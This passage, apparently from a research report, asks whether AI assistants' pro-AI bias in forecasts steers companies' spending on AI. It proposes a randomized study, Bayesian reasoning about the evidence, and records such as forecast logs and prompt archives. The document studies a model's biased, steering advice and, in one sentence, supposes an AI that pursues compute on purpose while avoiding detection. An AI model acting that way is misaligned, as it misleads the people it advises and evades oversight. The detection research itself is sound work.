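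An investigator would do better to look for mistakes that people were not making before. Suppose a model often gives a chip's power use as 1,400 watts when the maker's documents say 1,200. If twelve unrelated companies used 1,400 in their plans, and no published source contained that number, it would most likely have come from a model. The investigator still might not be able to tell which model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more. In one set of tests, two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to over 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

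### A feasible study of model updates

Plans that change with a model's bias would be the most informative of the eight signs, and an AI provider could test for them. Suppose a provider finds that its assistant forecasts demand for AI projects 10 per cent too high compared with matched projects, and trains a corrected version that reduces the excess to 2 per cent. It randomly assigns half of the business customers in the study to use the corrected version for six months while the other half keep the old one, so believers in AI are equally likely to be in either half.

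The sample could be 1,800 companies that already use the assistant for budgeting. Each would report its planned AI spending for the following year to an independent research team, before the study and again at the end. The team would calculate:

effect of the correction = growth in plans with the corrected version − growth in plans with the old version

The correction lowers forecasts by about 8 percentage points. If discussion within companies removes half of this difference, companies with the corrected version should plan to spend about 4 per cent less. The team would publish this prediction before seeing any results. The table uses invented numbers to show average planned spending in the two cases.

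| | Before | After, if slanted advice raises spending | After, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the corrected version | $10.0 million | $10.7 million | $11.1 million |
| Companies with the old version | $10.0 million | $11.1 million | $11.1 million |
| Difference in growth | | −4 points | 0 |

Plans change for many other reasons, so the team also needs a margin of error. If the growth of individual companies' plans has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the margin with 900 companies in each half is:

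margin of error = 1.96 × 30 × √(2/900) ≈ 2.8 points

With a margin of plus or minus 2.8 points, a difference of zero would count against steering of the predicted size, because it would exclude a fall of 4 points. A difference of −4 points would support steering of that size, and a difference of −2 points would be compatible with both the predicted effect and no effect. With only 100 companies in each half, the margin would be over 8 points and the study would be nearly useless.

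After FactSet added its AI assistant, the share of analysts' reports that cited FactSet rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 50 per cent, according to Xue and colleagues, so the later users were partly different people. The team should therefore keep each company in its randomly assigned group, even if the company switches to another assistant. Xue and colleagues also repeated their comparison with three rival data services that had not added a similar tool at the time, and found no such change. The team could similarly check that the correction does not change planned spending on delivery vans, which it should not affect.

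*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* used a model release in a similar way. It measured each company's exposure to agents before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, and found that more exposed companies posted fewer new jobs afterward. Exposure had not predicted job postings before the release, which makes the release a more plausible cause. But Claude Code 2.0 made agents much more capable, and an ordinary update like this could change AI spending for sound reasons. A study of steering needs two versions that are equally useful and differ only in their lean, and the team would have to test this beforehand.

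The provider might not want to run the study, since it earns money from AI spending and the result could be embarrassing. The companies would also have to know that they might get slanted forecasts. Knowing this could make them trust the assistant less, which would shrink the effect the team is trying to measure.

Even a clear result would apply only to AI customers, so it could not show whether a hyperscaler's own board had relied on a slanted forecast.

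### From a result to a probability

A likelihood ratio shows how far a result should change someone's opinion:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, someone gives a 2 per cent chance (odds of 2 to 98) to the hypothesis that slanted advice raises companies' planned AI spending by at least 4 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, like the other figures in this calculation.

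Suppose researchers then find that companies that rely on AI advice spend more on AI. They judge this finding 80 per cent likely if the hypothesis is true and 40 per cent likely if it is false, since companies that believe in AI would both take its advice and spend more on it. The ratio of these likelihoods is 2, so the odds double to 4 to 98, a probability of about 4 per cent.

Suppose instead that the study of model updates finds the predicted fall. This result might be 80 per cent likely if the hypothesis is true and 8 per cent likely if it is false, mainly because the correction might have made the assistant less useful without anyone noticing. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 20 to 98, or about 17 per cent. If the study does not find the fall, the ratio is 20/92, or about 0.22, and the probability drops to about 0.4 per cent.

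So a sceptic would still be fairly sceptical after one good study. A second study with another provider and different companies, also with a ratio of 10, would raise the probability from 17 to 67 per cent. That increase is reasonable only if any error in the first study is unlikely to have also affected the second.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of related indicators would exaggerate the evidence. Suppose heavy users of AI spend more on it, and their business cases contain the same assumptions as AI models' answers. If each finding has a ratio of 2, multiplying them gives 4, which raises the probability from 2 to 7.5 per cent. But enthusiasm for AI could produce both findings without any steering by AI, because enthusiasts spend more and read the optimistic articles that models learned from.

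The correct calculation uses the probability of the second finding once the first is known:

combined ratio = (0.80 × 0.85) / (0.40 × 0.75) ≈ 2.3

Once the first finding has appeared, the chance of also finding shared assumptions is 0.85 if the hypothesis is true and 0.75 if it is false. The second finding therefore raises the probability only to about 4.4 per cent, hardly more than the first finding alone. Multiplying 2 by 2 would wrongly treat the two findings as independent, the same mistake people made when they read UUNet's traffic claim in three places and counted each as separate evidence.

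The result also depends on who chooses the numbers. An AI developer and a critic of AI could reasonably disagree about whether a finding has a ratio of 2 or 10. They would have a more useful argument if both wrote down their ratios before the study began.

### Why detection may fail

Very few people decide most of the spending. Suppose the four largest hyperscalers agreed to a trial in which two of them, chosen by lot, used a corrected model for planning. There are only six ways to choose two out of four, so chance alone would produce even the most striking result at least one time in six. Researchers could study individual projects instead, but the same board and finance team would decide on many of them.

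The most important records are private, including the questions and answers missing from He's study of ChatGPT outages. OpenRouter's records show which models each anonymous user paid for and on which days, and they cover roughly 2 per cent of the tokens that AI models process worldwide. They would be excellent for showing when a user switched models, but researchers can't link an anonymous user to a company's capital budget.

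Reverse causation is a problem for any comparison without random assignment. A company that has already decided to build a data centre may use a chatbot more because it needs help with the plans. Its heavy use would come before the announcement and might look like the cause of the decision. Dates help only if they show when the directors decided to build.

Comparing human plans with AI-assisted ones is also getting harder. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89 per cent of papers in a large biomedical archive were AI-assisted by the end of 2025. Business plans may be different, but researchers might struggle to find a group of recent plans written without AI. Plans from before November 2022 predate ChatGPT but describe a different market. People and models also influence each other, since models learn from what people write and people now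 write with models.

No economy is free of AI, so none can serve as a comparison. Even a country that banned chatbots would buy cloud services from companies that use them, and its investors would follow the same share prices. Competition also makes steering hard to detect, because a company that expands on slanted advice looks no different from a rival that expands to keep up with it. The study of model updates could underestimate the effect for the same reason.

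A bias that all models share is harder still to detect from outside. If every model's forecasts are 10 per cent too high, companies that use different models will all plan too much capacity, and comparing those companies won't reveal the bias. This is a realistic concern, because all eleven models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested leaned towards AI. Detecting a shared bias would require a comparison with a corrected model or with a group that uses no model.

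These difficulties apply even if any steering is accidental. A system that pursued compute on purpose might also avoid leaving such signs.

### Records that would make the question answerable

The financial industry offers a partial precedent. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, suggests in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) that firms using generative AI could store prompts and answers, record which version of a model they used and when, have people check the answers, and keep track of what agents do. These suggestions are not new rules, and they are for brokers, not for companies that build data centres. But similar records for large investment projects would supply much of the missing data.

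| Record | Who would keep it | What it would allow | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own forecast before it consults a model, and its forecast afterwards | Companies | Measuring how far the advice changed the plan | A few minutes per forecast, if staff do it honestly |
| Prompts, answers and model versions for large projects | Companies | Tracing an assumption to a particular answer | Legal risk and the protection of secrets |
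| A second review of some projects by people who do not use AI | Companies | Comparing approvals with and without AI analysis | Reviewers' time and slower decisions |
| The origin of each project's main demand forecast | Companies, with checks by auditors | Distinguishing many sources from one repeated source | Higher audit fees |
| Old model versions and the results of bias tests at each release | AI providers | Testing later what a model would have advised | Computing capacity and the exposure of trade secrets |
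| Combined trading by AI-advised clients | Investment platforms and regulators | Measuring how far clients move together | Agreement on common standards |

Recording people's forecasts before they consult a model probably gives the most information for its cost. Parra-Moyano and colleagues could measure how ChatGPT users changed their minds about Nvidia because everyone had first made a private forecast. A company could ask its planning teams to do the same for any project above about $50 million. If 200 projects a year each needed five hours of record-keeping at $100 an hour, the cost would be $100,000, a tiny fraction of the price of one data hall.

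The legal risk of keeping prompts could be much larger. If a project fails, shareholders who sue the company may demand the conversations, and one careless question from a manager could look terrible in court. Staff who know this may ask their questions on a personal phone, so the official record would miss important advice. Companies might accept a duty to keep prompts more readily if an independent archive held the records and released only anonymous data to researchers, after a delay of several years.

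Auditors could check that the records exist and trace the main forecast to its source, as Odlyzko and Dreazen did with UUNet's claim. They would not have to judge whether the forecast was right. If they traced it to a chatbot's answer that had no source, they could report that. Auditors' own use of AI would complicate this work, especially if they asked the same model whether the forecast looked reasonable.

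Regulators could learn something about AI-advised investors without seeing anyone's account. Kohli proposes that each platform put its clients' net trades on a common scale, with an average of zero and a variance of one, and add them up. The platforms would then combine their sums using a method that hides the separate figures, and add random noise for further privacy. If *N* is the number of clients and *S* is the combined sum on a given day, then:

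effective number of independent investors = *N*² / (average of *S*² − variance of the noise)

Suppose there are 1,000 clients. If they all trade independently, the average of *S*², after removing the noise, is about 1,000, and the formula gives 1,000. If they all make the same trades, the average is 1,000,000 and the formula gives 1. An average of 500,000 gives 2, meaning the 1,000 clients act like two independent clients. In Kohli's simulation, strict privacy protection for 100,000 clients changed the answer by only about 0.2 per cent.

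This measure would show that clients were moving together, but not what they were buying. A regulator could ask for a second sum covering only shares in chip makers, hyperscalers and neoclouds, and compare it with the same sum for clients with human advisers. The comparison would still be open to reverse causation, because clients who choose an AI adviser may already like AI companies more. It would also leave out everything companies build with their own money.

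Old model versions may be the most urgent record to keep. A researcher in 2030 could still find a company's 2026 capital spending in its accounts, but could not run a deleted model to see how it would have responded to the plan behind it.
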